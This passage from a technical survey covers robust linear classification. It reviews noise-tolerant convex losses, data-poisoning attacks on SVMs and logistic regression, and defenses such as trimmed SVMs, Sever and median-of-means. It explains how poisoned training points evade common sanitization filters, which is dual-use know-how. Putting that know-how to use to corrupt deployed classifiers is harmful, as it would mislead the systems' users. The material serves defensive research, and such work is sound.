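An ordinary SVM can also become an unhinged classifier. If the penalty on ‖w‖² is so strong that no training point reaches a margin of 1, the hinge loss equals 1 − z on all of them. Van Rooyen and colleagues conclude that strong regularization makes an SVM robust to random flips, and they prove a similar result for smooth convex potentials. But such an SVM has the same weakness on clean data as the unhinged loss.

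### Using the noise rate

A convex loss is enough when labels are flipped at random, the learner knows the flip rate η, and the clean data have a margin. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) uses a convex loss that adds (1 − λ)|w·x| when w disagrees with a point's observed label and subtracts λ|w·x| when it agrees, where w has length at most 1. If λ = η, the average loss is zero at every point where w matches the clean label and (1 − 2η)|w·x| at every point where it doesn't. With λ slightly above η, and a little random noise added to the inputs to rule out useless fits such as w = 0, minimizing this loss provably finds a nearly perfect linear classifier.

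This cancellation requires the same flip probability at every point. In the Massart noise model, the probability can vary from point to point, as long as it never exceeds η. On average, this flips no more labels than a constant rate of η would, but the learner no longer knows how much to correct for at each point. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that for any decreasing convex loss and any sufficiently small margin γ, there is a distribution on which the best fit has an error rate of at least the smaller of η/(8γ) and one half. With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.025, this lower bound is 50 percent.

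They still found a use for convex losses under Massart noise. Their algorithm minimizes the loss above, keeps its predictions only for points far from the fitted boundary, and repeats this on the remaining points. It outputs a list of linear classifiers, each applied to the inputs that the earlier ones left undecided. The list's error rate on the noisy labels is at most slightly above η.

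## 2012 onward: Experiments with deliberately chosen training points

The proofs that convex losses can fail use specially constructed datasets. Experiments on real data show how much harm someone can do by adding a few points to an ordinary training set, an attack known as data poisoning. These experiments assume a well-informed attacker, who sees all the clean data before choosing the new points and knows how the learner will train the classifier. In most of the later experiments, the attacker also knows the test data. The attacker cannot remove or change any clean data. All the experiments below train linear classifiers with convex losses, mostly the hinge loss. "3 percent added" means three added points for every hundred clean ones, which makes the corruption rate η about 2.9 percent.

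### One image among a hundred

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) trained SVMs to distinguish handwritten 7s from 1s, 9s from 8s and 4s from 0s, using 784-pixel images from the standard MNIST collection. They added one image to each training set of 100. When the added image was a randomly chosen digit with the wrong label, the SVMs had an error rate of 2 to 5 percent. Adjusting its pixels to do as much harm as possible raised the error rate to 15 to 20 percent. The corruption rate was about 1 percent in both cases, so the increase came entirely from the position of the added point.

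The adjusted images were not blatant errors. For example, the adjustment straightened the bottom of a 7 labeled "1", which made it look more like a 1.

These figures come from individual runs. In repeated runs, the error rose steadily with the number of added points, but it varied a lot from run to run. The training sets were also very small. A linear classifier with 784 weights can usually fit 100 images whatever their labels, so one bad image has more influence than it would among thousands.

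### The learner and the attacker as two players

Trying out attacks cannot rule out a worse one that nobody has thought of. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage from any attack. Their learner first discards every point outside a permitted region, such as points too far from the average of their class, and then minimizes a convex loss. There are n clean points, and the attacker adds k points inside the region. The argument has four steps:

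1. If the training set is large and the weights are not too long, the average loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training points.
2. The loss is never negative, so the total loss on the clean points is at most the total on the clean and added points together. The learner minimizes this combined total, and the attacker tries to make its minimum as high as possible.
3. In reality the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Letting the learner move first can only help the attacker, who then sees the classifier before choosing the points. The result of this reversed game is therefore an upper limit for the real one.
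4. In the reversed game, the attacker's best response is to put all k points wherever in the permitted region the loss is highest.

For any choice of w and b, the average loss on clean data is then at most about

average clean loss + (k/n) × (highest loss in the permitted region).

The goal is to find the w and b that minimize this limit, which a computer can do because the loss is convex. The size of the region affects only the second term. A larger region contains points with a higher loss, so each added point can do more damage. The argument also assumes that the filter discards too few clean points to change the fit.

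The earlier example with ten positives at +1 and ten negatives at −1 shows how the limit behaves. Suppose the learner accepts one added point anywhere between −R and R, with either label. The fit f(x) = x has no loss on the clean points, and the highest loss in the region is 1 + R, so the limit is

(1 + R)/20.

No other fit gives a lower limit while R is below 20. With R = 3, the average hinge loss on the clean points is at most 0.2, so the classifier gets at most 4 of the 20 wrong. With R = 19, the limit is 1, which allows all 20 to be wrong, and the fit collapses just beyond that distance. For smaller R, the limit is too pessimistic, because the hinge fit still gets all the clean points right. The limit is loose because step 2 counts the far point's loss as if it belonged to the clean points.

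Ben-David and colleagues' guarantee of (B + 1)η rests on similar reasoning, but a computer can evaluate Steinhardt and colleagues' version for a particular dataset and filter. The calculation also produces an actual attack, so one can compare the limit with damage known to be possible. Steinhardt and colleagues warn that their limits would not hold for nonconvex losses, because an attacker could then try to trap training in a bad local minimum.

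### When the filter depends on the poisoned data

They applied the method to SVMs with two filters used together. One discards points too far from the average of their class. The other does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. In the first experiments, the filters used the true averages, which wouldn't be available in practice.

One dataset consisted of 13,007 MNIST images of 1s and 7s. Another, Dogfish, had 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features that a neural network computed from each. The third had 25,000 film reviews from IMDB, with the counts of 89,527 different words as features.

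| Dataset | Points added | Averages used by the filters | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 30% | True | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | 30% | True | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | 3% | True | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 30% | From the poisoned data | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | From the poisoned data | 1% | 22% |

The 4 percent in the first two rows is the highest error that any of the tested attacks caused. The calculated limits on the error from any possible attack were 7 percent for MNIST and 10 percent for Dogfish. The IMDB reviews were much easier to attack, even though the filters used the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the permitted region without moving the two classes further apart.

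The last two rows are more realistic, because the learner has to compute the averages from data that include the attacker's points. Those points shift the averages, which rotates the line between them, and the second filter then accepts points far outside the original region. This takes a lot of added data, however, and the method could still certify that both image datasets were safe with up to 5 percent added.

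### Harmful points that look ordinary

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested a wider range of filters at a lower corruption rate, as they describe in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Besides the two filters above, they tried three that discard

- points with a high loss after a first fit to all the data;
- points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour;
- points that deviate from the main directions in which the data vary.

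Each filter removed 5 percent of the points in each class, and an SVM was then trained on the rest. An attack had to succeed against every filter, so the results below are for the filter that worked best against it.

Adding 3 percent deliberately chosen training points raised the SVM's error rate on a set of Enron emails, which it sorted into spam and ordinary mail, from 3 to 24 percent. The error rate rose from 12 to 29 percent on the IMDB reviews and from 1 to 8 percent on Dogfish. It hardly changed from 0.7 percent on MNIST images of 1s and 7s, but rose from 7.5 to 13.7 percent for an SVM that classified all ten digits.

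Distance filters miss such points partly because ordinary points are also far from the average when there are many features. The Enron data have 5,116 features. If these were independent and each had a standard deviation of 1, a typical clean email would be about √5,116, or 72, from the average, with small deviations in thousands of directions. A harmful point could be equally far from the average but deviate by 72 standard deviations in a single direction. Adding 3 percent of such points would shift the average in that direction by about two standard deviations, and a filter that measures only total distance would keep them all. Real word counts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates the effect.

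The loss filter has a different weakness, because once an attack has moved the fit, the harmful points can be among those with the lowest loss. In the 21-point example with the mislabelled point at 30, the hinge fit is −1 everywhere, so the mislabelled point has a loss of 0 and each of the ten positives has a loss of 2. A filter that discards the points with the highest loss would remove positives and keep the outlier.

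The nearest-neighbour filter fails if harmful points lie close together, because each then has near neighbours. Bunching the points does not make them less effective. Koh and colleagues proved that if the permitted region for each label is convex, an attacker can produce any achievable hinge or logistic fit with copies of two distinct points, one for each label. For the hinge loss, this is because the combined effect of several misclassified points with the same label depends only on the sum of their positions.

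*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) likewise traces the failure of common filters to the assumption that harmful points lie far from the clean data. Koh and colleagues still call the filter based on distance from the class average essential, because without it an attacker could change the fit arbitrarily. The loss filter and the filter along the line between the class averages each reduced the error by a few percentage points, while the other two filters contributed almost nothing.

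Two changes to the training method did not help much either. With the distance filter in place, stronger regularization generally increased the error. Koh and colleagues suggest that regularization makes it harder for the classifier to fit both the clean and the harmful points. When the classifier was trained with logistic loss instead of the hinge loss the attacker had expected, the attacks still worked against every filter except the loss filter.

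### Chosen positions and flipped labels

An attacker who can only flip labels is much weaker than one who can also choose the positions of the added points. On the Enron data, Koh and colleagues also tried an attack that adds copies of real emails with the opposite label, choosing the emails for the harm they would do. Adding 3 percent raised the error rate by about 2 percentage points, even though the learner used only the distance filter. Attacks that also chose the positions raised it by 15 to 20 points against stronger filters. Steinhardt and colleagues also found that adding copies of clean points with the opposite label did little damage on the image data and failed on IMDB.

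Flipping labels at random gives the attacker even less control. Biggio and colleagues' experiment offers the most direct comparison because both versions add one image to the same training set.

### Why some datasets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, compared seven datasets without any filter. They added 3 percent poisoned points to each and recorded the highest error from several of the best known attacks. The poisoned points had to stay within the limits of the data format, such as the range of pixel values.

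A learner that directly minimizes the number of training errors is a useful benchmark for these results. Such a learner would get at most one more clean point wrong for each added point, because the best classifier for the clean data makes at most one extra error per added point, and the learner would not choose a classifier with more total errors. With 3 percent added, its training error on the clean data could therefore rise by at most 3 percentage points. Suya and colleagues use the same threshold, calling an attack effective if it raises the test error by more than the percentage of points added.

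| Dataset | Hinge, before | Hinge, after | Logistic, before | Logistic, after | Separation / spread | Separation / region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 2.9% | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 24.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 10.9% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 4.44 | 0.14 |
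| Dogfish | 0.8% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 8.5% | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 34.8% | 2.5% | 35.6% | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron, filtered | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0.3% | 33.3% | 1.18 | 0.01 |

For the first three datasets, the increase is about 3 points or less. For Enron, it is more than ten times the benchmark. The hinge and logistic losses give similar results, so the dataset matters far more than the choice between them. On the 1s and 7s, about 390 added images did less harm than the single image that Biggio and colleagues added to a set of 100.

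The initial error rate poorly predicts vulnerability to attack. Removing the 3 percent of Enron emails closest to the boundary lowers the initial error to 0.2 percent, but the attack does as much damage as before. Adult has by far the highest initial error, yet that error is hard to increase.

The last two columns give the ratios that Suya and colleagues propose as an explanation, measured for the SVM. Separation is the gap between the two classes' average values of w·x, where w is fitted to the clean data. Spread is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, and region size is the full range of w·x over all points the attacker may add. Large ratios mean the classes are far apart and even the most extreme permitted point is not much further out than ordinary ones.

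In the 21-point example, the second ratio is 1/L, the same as the rescaled margin, and the fit collapses when this ratio falls to roughly the share of added points. The real datasets loosely follow this pattern. With 3 percent added, Enron's ratio of 0.01 is below 0.03, Dogfish's is slightly above it, and the ratios of the resistant datasets are far above it. However, there is no sharp threshold because real classes are spread out.

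Suya and colleagues tested the effect of region size by letting the attacker use impossible pixel values in the images of 1s and 7s. The clean data stayed the same, and only the upper limit for each pixel changed:

| Highest permitted pixel value | Separation / region size | Increase in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the real limit) | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
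| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

In another test, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it, which reduced the separation relative to the spread. The damage increased from 2.4 to as much as 8.1 points, but the region-size ratio also fell, so this test does not isolate the effect of separation. They describe the overall evidence as correlational and leave the cause open.

The results for Adult and Dogfish need some caution. For Adult, the ratios in the table leave out test points that the clean fit misclassified. Including them lowers the first ratio from 9.65 to 1.45, which would make Adult look nearly as vulnerable as Enron by that measure. On Dogfish, the attacker saw and exploited the test images. The error reached 31.8 percent on those images but only 6.5 percent on the clean training images, and Suya and colleagues took both into account for their main result.

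Filters help by shrinking the region where added training points can lie. With the distance filter and the filter along the line between the class averages, the error on Enron reached 28.8 percent instead of 34.8. The filters helped more on the images of 1s and 7s, where adding 10 percent more training points raised the error by 7.7 percentage points without the filters and by 1.0 with them. But the filters also discard useful clean images, and doubled the initial error from 1.2 to 2.4 percent.

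The datasets that resist known attacks may still be vulnerable to better ones. For the 1s and 7s with 3 percent added and no filter, an upper limit of the kind that Steinhardt and colleagues introduced is 20.1 percent, while the most any attack achieved was 3.6 percent. For Dogfish the limit is 34.9 percent. On Enron, some attacks did less damage when they could add more points, although an ideal attack never would.

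### Linear classifiers on learned features

Many practical classifiers are linear models trained on features from a pretrained neural network. Suya and colleagues tested how the quality of these features affects an attack, using photographs of trucks and ships from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. They took features from LeNet, a small early network, and from several stages in the training of ResNet18, a deeper one. The attacker could add only points whose features each fell within that feature's range in the clean data.

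Better features made the linear classifier harder to attack. They increased both separation relative to spread and separation relative to region size, and each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the rise in error. The networks that produced the features had trucks and ships in their training data. When Suya and colleagues removed both classes from that data, the correlations were −0.66 for the first ratio and −0.90 for the second. Both versions used networks trained on clean data, so the experiments do not cover an attacker who can also corrupt the features.

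## 2014 onward: Estimators that remove or filter suspect points

A filter that runs once, before or after an ordinary fit, can keep harmful points and discard clean ones. The estimators in this section remove or filter points during fitting, so each new fit changes which points look suspect. Some drop the points with the worst margins, and others keep outliers from distorting the gradient used in training.

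### An SVM that ignores its worst points

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, studied an SVM that leaves out a fixed fraction μ of the training points. For any candidate w and b, rank the n training points from the lowest margin to the highest. The method drops the first μn points and averages the margins of the next (ν − μ)n, where ν is a second constant, larger than μ. It looks for the w and b that minimize

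½‖w‖² − (ν − μ) × (average margin of the points ranked μn + 1 to νn).

Points ranked beyond νn have no effect, just as points with large margins have none under the hinge loss. With μ = 0 this is the ν-SVM, which gives the same classifier as the ordinary SVM for matching values of ν and C. Its hinge has its corner at a threshold ρ learned in training, instead of at 1.

The ranking changes with the fit, so the problem is not convex. Kanamori and colleagues use the same kind of procedure as for the ramp loss:

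1. Rank the points by their margins under the current fit and mark the lowest μn.
2. Fit again, charging the marked points max(ρ, z) and all others max(0, ρ − z).
3. Stop if the objective has not changed. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

As with the ramp loss, the marked points do not affect the new fit. The procedure stops after finitely many rounds, but it may not find the best fit.

In the 21-point example, let μn = 1 and νn = 11. A fit with b = 0 and a positive slope w drops the mislabelled point at L, and the next ten points all have margin w. The objective is then ½w² − 10w/21, which is lowest at w = 10/21. This is the best fit overall, and its boundary is at 0 for every L. If nothing is trimmed and the other ten or eleven worst points still count, the far point adds wL/21 to the objective, and the slope falls to zero once L exceeds 10.

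The result still depends on the initial fit. If L = 30 and the procedure starts from the constant fit f(x) = −1, step 1 marks one of the positives, and the next fit is f(x) = 0 everywhere. All 21 margins are then equal, so the procedure recovers only if it happens to mark the far point.

### The breakdown theorem

Let r be the share of the smaller class in the clean data, and suppose an adversary may replace μn points, the same number that the method drops. Kanamori and colleagues require μ < r/2, because otherwise the adversary could replace half of the smaller class. Under this assumption, they proved that w stays bounded for all possible replacements exactly when

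ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).

They define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of replaced points that an estimator can tolerate. The breakdown point of w is μ if the inequality holds and lower if it fails. They show that it cannot be higher in general by constructing a dataset on which one more replacement breaks the estimator, though the estimator may withstand more on other datasets.

When the classes are balanced (r = 0.5) and μ = 0.1, the limit on ν − μ is 0.6. If the smaller class has 30 percent of the points, the limit drops to 0.2.

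Counting the points explains the difference. Out of 1,000 points, 300 belong to the smaller class. The adversary relabels 100 of them and trimming may remove another 100, which leaves 100 with the smaller class's label. If ν − μ is 0.25, the objective averages over 250 points, so at least 150 of them carry the larger class's label. Shifting the intercept towards that label improves at least 150 margins and worsens at most 100 by the same amount, so the objective falls without limit and no best fit exists. If ν − μ is 0.2, the objective averages over 200 points, and the two groups can balance at 100 each.

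The theorem guarantees only that w stays bounded, and a classifier with bounded w can still misclassify points. The same count applies to the untrimmed ν-SVM, whose w stays bounded under a corruption rate η as long as ν is at most 2(r − η). In the 21-point example, trimming helps by keeping the slope from vanishing, which the theorem does not cover.

The intercept b needs a separate argument. With a bounded kernel, such as the Gaussian, a bounded w keeps w·Φ(x) bounded at every outlier, where Φ(x) is the feature vector of x. Kanamori and colleagues show that the intercept then has the same breakdown point as w. With a linear kernel, w·x can be very large at a distant outlier even if w is short, and the outlier can affect the choice of b. Their guarantee for b then reaches μ only if ν − μ is also greater than 2μ. For r = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, any value of ν − μ between 0.2 and 0.6 satisfies both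 conditions. For r = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, no value does. With ν − μ = 0.1, the guarantee for the intercept holds when up to just under 5 percent of the points are replaced, instead of 10 percent.

In practice, r is unknown because the adversary may have changed some labels. Suppose the smaller class makes up a share r′ of the contaminated data, and there are fewer than half as many outliers as points in the smaller clean class. Then r lies between 2r′/3 and the smaller of 2r′ and 0.5. If r′ is 0.3, for example, r could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. With μ = 0.05, values of ν − μ below 0.2 are safe for every r in that range, and values above 0.8 are safe for none.

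### Trimmed, ramp-loss and ordinary SVMs compared

To test the inequality, Kanamori and colleagues generated two interleaved spirals, one per class, and replaced some of the positives with random outliers. In one example, 10 percent of the 200 points were outliers. They repeated the experiment 30 times for each setting of μ and ν and recorded the worst result. When a setting violated the inequality, the fit became very large and the worst test error was close to 50 percent. When a setting satisfied it, classifiers with a Gaussian kernel stayed bounded and had a lower worst-case error. Classifiers with a linear kernel also stayed bounded, but their error was about 50 percent even on clean data because a straight boundary cannot separate two spirals.

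They also compared three SVMs on standard datasets. They relabelled some positives in the training data as negative and left the test data clean. These are the average test errors with a linear kernel:

| Dataset and share of all labels flipped | Trimmed | Ramp loss | Ordinary ν-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, none | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Breast cancer, 10% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
| Diabetes, none | 23.7% | 23.2% | 24.6% |
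| Diabetes, 10% | 28.0% | 29.9% | 33.0% |
| Spam, none | 8.3% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| Spam, 10% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Satellite images, none | 9.7% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Satellite images, 10% | 14.8% | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Flipping labels only in the smaller class is a harsher test than flipping them at random. Flipping 10 percent of all labels this way changes about a quarter of the positives in the spam data and over 40 percent in the satellite data. Trimming reduces accuracy only slightly on clean data and improves it by one to five percentage points when 10 percent of labels are flipped. With 15 percent of the diabetes labels flipped, however, the three errors were between 33.8 and 35.1 percent, close to the error of about 35 percent from always predicting "negative".

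Kanamori and colleagues chose μ, ν and C by five-fold cross-validation on the contaminated training data. When they used a single validation set instead, the trimmed SVM was no longer reliably better than the others.

### A small loss with a large gradient

Trimming by margin or loss can miss an outlier that has already distorted the fit, as the poisoning experiments showed, but the outlier's gradient can still reveal it. Logistic regression on the 21 points with L = 30 gives a slope of about −0.02 and an intercept of about −0.07. At this fit the points have these losses and pulls:

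| Point | Loss | Pull on w |
|---|---|---|
| Each positive at +1 | 0.74 | 0.52 upward |
| Each negative at −1 | 0.67 | 0.49 upward |
| Mislabelled point at 30 | 0.41 | 10.1 downward |

The mislabelled point has the smallest loss, but its gradient is about 20 times as large as that of any clean point because it balances the gradients of all twenty clean points. Several methods therefore use gradients to identify suspect points.

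### Robust averages of gradients

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights w against the average of the training points' gradients. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) observe that the gradient of the expected loss is a mean, so they keep the convex loss but replace the ordinary average with a robust estimator of a mean. At each step, they compute every point's gradient at the current w, combine the gradients with this estimator, and move w against the result. If w leaves a permitted set of weights, they return it to the nearest point in the set.

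A robust mean is harder to find with many features. Suppose the clean values have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 5,116 features, the number in the Enron spam data, and an adversary adds 3 percent outliers. The median of each feature can move by only about 0.04. But if all the medians move that far, the total shift is about 2.7, and it grows with the number of features. Prasad and colleagues therefore build on newer mean estimators that theoretical computer scientists developed to cope with outliers in high dimensions.

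The accuracy of the final fit depends on both the gradient estimate and the shape of the loss. If the estimate is always within δ of the true gradient, descent can stop at a point where the true gradient is as large as δ. If the expected loss has curvature of at least τ in every direction, this point lies within δ/τ of the best w.

For logistic loss, τ can be very small because the curvature falls from 0.25 at z = 0 to about 0.007 at z = 5, and it approaches zero as w grows. Prasad and colleagues therefore restrict w to a bounded set. They analyze both data contaminated under Huber's model and clean data with heavy tails. In their experiments on simulated and real data, their estimators outperformed several competitors.

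Later work keeps this estimator but changes the optimization method. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (2023) also robustly estimates the matrix of second derivatives, which Newton's method needs. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (2025) studies accelerated versions of gradient descent.

### Sever

Computing a robust mean at every step is slow. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, do it only after ordinary training has finished. Their method, also called Sever, repeats the following steps:

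1. Fit a classifier to the remaining points in the usual way.
2. Compute each point's gradient at this fit and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction along which the resulting vectors vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
4. Give each point a score equal to the square of its component in this direction.
5. If the scores add up to less than a threshold, stop. Otherwise, draw a random number between 0 and the highest score, and remove every point whose score is at least that high.

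For the logistic fit above, the mislabelled point scores about 102 and no clean point scores more than 0.3. The first round always removes the mislabelled point, and each clean point has at most a 0.3 percent chance of being removed in the same round. The next fit puts the boundary back at 0. That fit needs a limit on the length of w, because the remaining points of the two classes no longer overlap.

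With many features, a gradient's direction matters more than its size. A distance filter misses the harmful points in the earlier Enron illustration, which lie 72 standard deviations away in a single direction. But adding 3 percent of such points to the data raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 146. Sever checks for this kind of excess variance in the gradients instead of the positions.

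Sever's guarantee covers nasty noise at rate η. It assumes that at every permitted w, the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and their average is close to the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a fit at which the true gradient has norm at most a constant times σ√η, plus the error of the training method. The number of features does not appear in this bound.

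For hinge and logistic loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues also assume that the inputs have a mean square of at most 1 in every direction and that not too many inputs lie near any one hyperplane. Given enough data, the expected loss is then within about η^(1/4) of the lowest possible, up to constant and logarithmic factors. This rate is weak, since η^(1/4) is 0.32 at a corruption rate η of 1 percent, and halving it requires a corruption rate 16 times lower. The bound also applies to the loss, not the error rate, so it guarantees little about accuracy when even the best linear classifier has a high loss. But unlike earlier bounds for the plain hinge loss, it does not require a margin.

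### How Sever performed

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the points in each round, separately for each class. They compared it with fits to random subsets and with filters based on loss, gradient size, distance from the mean and distance from the mean gradient.

On simulated data with 500 features, an SVM had an error of 5.8 percent without outliers. With 1.5 percent outliers, some attacks raised the error above 30 percent for the loss filter but barely changed it for Sever. With up to 3 percent outliers, the attacks that hurt Sever most raised its error to 9.05 percent.

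The Sever paper tests Sever and other methods on the Enron spam data, using the poisoning method of Koh and colleagues with 96 different settings. Without outliers, the error was 3 percent. With 1 percent outliers, Sever's worst error was 7.3 percent, while the other methods' worst errors ranged from 13.4 to 20.5 percent. With 3 percent outliers, Sever's error was at most 7 percent in 42 of 48 attacks but reached 13.5 percent in one of the other six.

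Those six attacks succeeded because some outliers had margins above 1, and so no gradient under hinge loss, as long as other outliers kept the boundary in the wrong place. Sever could detect them only after removing the others. Adding a third round of removal, with fewer points removed per round, reduced the error to 7.4 percent or less in all six cases.

These attacks were not designed against Sever, although the reported figures come from the settings that harmed it most. The tests also used information that a user would lack. The share of points Sever removed depended on the true outlier fraction, and the regularization was set using the clean data.

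In related experiments with linear regression, most of the other filters did worse than using no filter. They mostly removed clean points, which made the outliers a larger share of the points that remained.

### Medians of block averages

The median-of-means estimator divides the data into K blocks of equal size, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. An outlier affects only its own block's average. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains that the estimate remains acceptable if K is at least twice the number of outliers, because the outliers then fall in at most half of the blocks.

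Lecué, Lerasle and Mathieu (2018) applied this to classification in *Robust classification via MOM minimization*, choosing the classifier with the lowest median block loss. Each training step computes the average loss of every block, finds the block with the median value and updates the classifier using only that block's gradient. If the 21 points are split into three blocks of seven, the fit f(x) = x has a hinge loss of 0 in the two blocks without the far point, so its median loss is 0 however large L is.

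Lecué and colleagues prove that the method's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the sample size n grows, which is the standard "slow" rate. This holds even with some outliers present, as long as the clean data have a finite second moment. They illustrate the method on simulated and real data.

The number of outliers limits block size. At a corruption rate η, K must be at least about 2ηn, so a block can have at most about 1/(2η) points, or 10 points with 5 percent outliers. If single values have a standard deviation of σ, the average of such a block has a standard deviation of about σ√(2η), the same √η dependence as in Sever's bound. More data gives more blocks but not larger ones, so an adversary who controls a fixed fraction of the points can still cause an error of this order.

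Prasad and colleagues point out that an earlier median-of-means method by Hsu and Sabato has strong guarantees but performed poorly in practice, as Hsu and Sabato themselves noted.

### Skipping high losses during training

Stochastic gradient descent updates w with one randomly chosen training point at a time, so each update takes little computation even on large datasets. Haddock, Ma and Rebrova (2026), in *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add a filter to each step. Their method draws k points, computes their losses, keeps the fraction q with the lowest losses and uses one of these at random. Setting q = 1 gives ordinary stochastic gradient descent, while q = 1/k always selects the point with the lowest loss, a rule that Shah and colleagues studied in 2020. The method never discards a point permanently, so a clean point that fits badly at first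 can still be used later.

Their main theorem allows outliers to pass the filter. If the dataset contains s outliers, both qk and (1 − q)k must exceed s. For s = 10 and q = 0.8, each step must draw more than 50 points, regardless of the size of the dataset. The losses must be smooth and nonnegative, and every clean point must have zero loss at the right solution. Near that solution, the clean points above the cutoff have small losses, so the cutoff is small too. Any outlier below the cutoff therefore has a small loss, and because that loss is smooth and nonnegative, its gradient is also small. If the clean losses also curve upward strongly enough, the expected squared distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor in each step.

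The theorem does not cover the usual classifiers, because the logistic loss is never zero and the hinge loss has a corner. The curvature it requires also rises with the smoothness constant of the outliers, which for logistic loss can be as large as ‖x‖²/4. A point with large ‖x‖ could therefore violate the conditions even if its loss is small.

A second theorem covers small k and depends on the probability of choosing an outlier. If every clean loss is below every outlier's loss, this probability is at most

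exp(−2k(1 − η − q)²).

With 10 percent outliers and q = 0.8, the limit is 14 percent for k = 100 and 0.005 percent for k = 500. Haddock and colleagues describe this as an idealized case in which the starting point is good and the outliers have large losses. In the logistic fit to the 21 points at L = 30, by contrast, the outlier has a smaller loss than every clean point.

The experiments used logistic and hinge loss on 200 points in two well-separated clusters, with some labels flipped. With q = 1 − η and all 200 losses computed in each step, the filter gave a lower loss on the clean points than ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and weights closer to those of a clean fit. When 10 percent of all labels were flipped, all in one class, the filtered logistic classifier classified every clean point correctly, while the ordinary one misclassified some. With hinge loss and 5 percent of labels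 flipped, the filtered and ordinary boundaries looked much the same. Always choosing the point with the lowest loss made training stall, because such points already fit well and had almost no gradient. The flipped points lay inside the ordinary clusters, so these tests do not show how the filter performs on bad leverage points.

### As many features as training points

Trimming can fail badly when there are as many features as training points. In *Robust and Sparse Generalized Linear Models for High-Dimensional Data*, Kang and Kang (2026) compared logistic estimators on simulated data with 100 training points and 100 or 200 features, of which only ten mattered. The estimators included the ordinary lasso and a trimmed elastic net, which leaves out the worst-fitting points and combines the lasso's penalty with the usual penalty on ‖w‖². Kang and Kang ran the trimmed elastic net once with a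 penalty close to the lasso's and once with the best mixture of the two penalties.

Their own estimators choose w so that the inputs, paired with the labels the model predicts, resemble the observed data. They measure the resemblance with a bounded kernel, which limits the effect of any single point. The full version compares all pairs of points, and the reduced version compares each point only with the model's prediction for it.

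This table gives the error on clean test data for 100 correlated features. Kang and Kang created outliers by moving the relevant features of some training points to values near 20. In one setting, they also flipped those points' labels.

| Training data | Lasso | Trimmed, near-lasso penalty | Trimmed, mixed penalty | Kernel, full | Kernel, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 13.3% | 16.2% | 17.1% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
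| 10%, two relevant features moved | 12.3% | 16.3% | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 10%, all ten moved | 43.1% | 45.9% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 12.7% |
| 10%, all ten moved and labels flipped | 44.3% | 46.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% | 17.3% |

The trimmed elastic net was worse than the lasso in every row, and neither worked when all ten features had moved. Of Kang and Kang's two estimators, only the reduced version kept its accuracy. The full version was about as inaccurate as the lasso in the last two rows, although Kang and Kang describe both as resilient.

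The lasso and the trimmed estimators failed in different ways. All ten true slopes are 1, so a fit with w = 0 has a squared distance of 10 from the true w. When all ten features were moved in 10 percent of the points, the lasso's squared distance was 9.8, which suggests that its slopes were close to zero. The trimmed estimators had squared distances of 18.2 and 16.6, so they estimated the slopes less accurately than setting every slope to zero would have.

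Kang and Kang suggest that existing robust methods perform poorly with bad leverage points when there are many features. This is likely because a linear classifier with 100 features can fit almost any labels on 100 points. The outliers may then have low losses, which makes it hard for trimming to identify them.

### When the outlier fraction is wrong

All of these methods need a guess at the number of outliers, whether it enters as μ, as a number of blocks or as a quantile. If the guess is too low, some outliers keep their full effect. For example, if the 21-point example has a second mislabelled point at L but the trimmed SVM still drops only one point and averages the next ten, the remaining far point brings the slope to zero once L exceeds 9. In a median-of-means estimate with too few blocks, outliers can fall in half of the blocks and control the median.

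Overestimating the fraction of outliers wastes clean data. Median-of-means blocks become smaller, so their averages are noisier. If 10 percent of the points are positive and μ is 0.1, the trimmed SVM can drop every positive point and classify everything as negative, even though the data contain no outliers.

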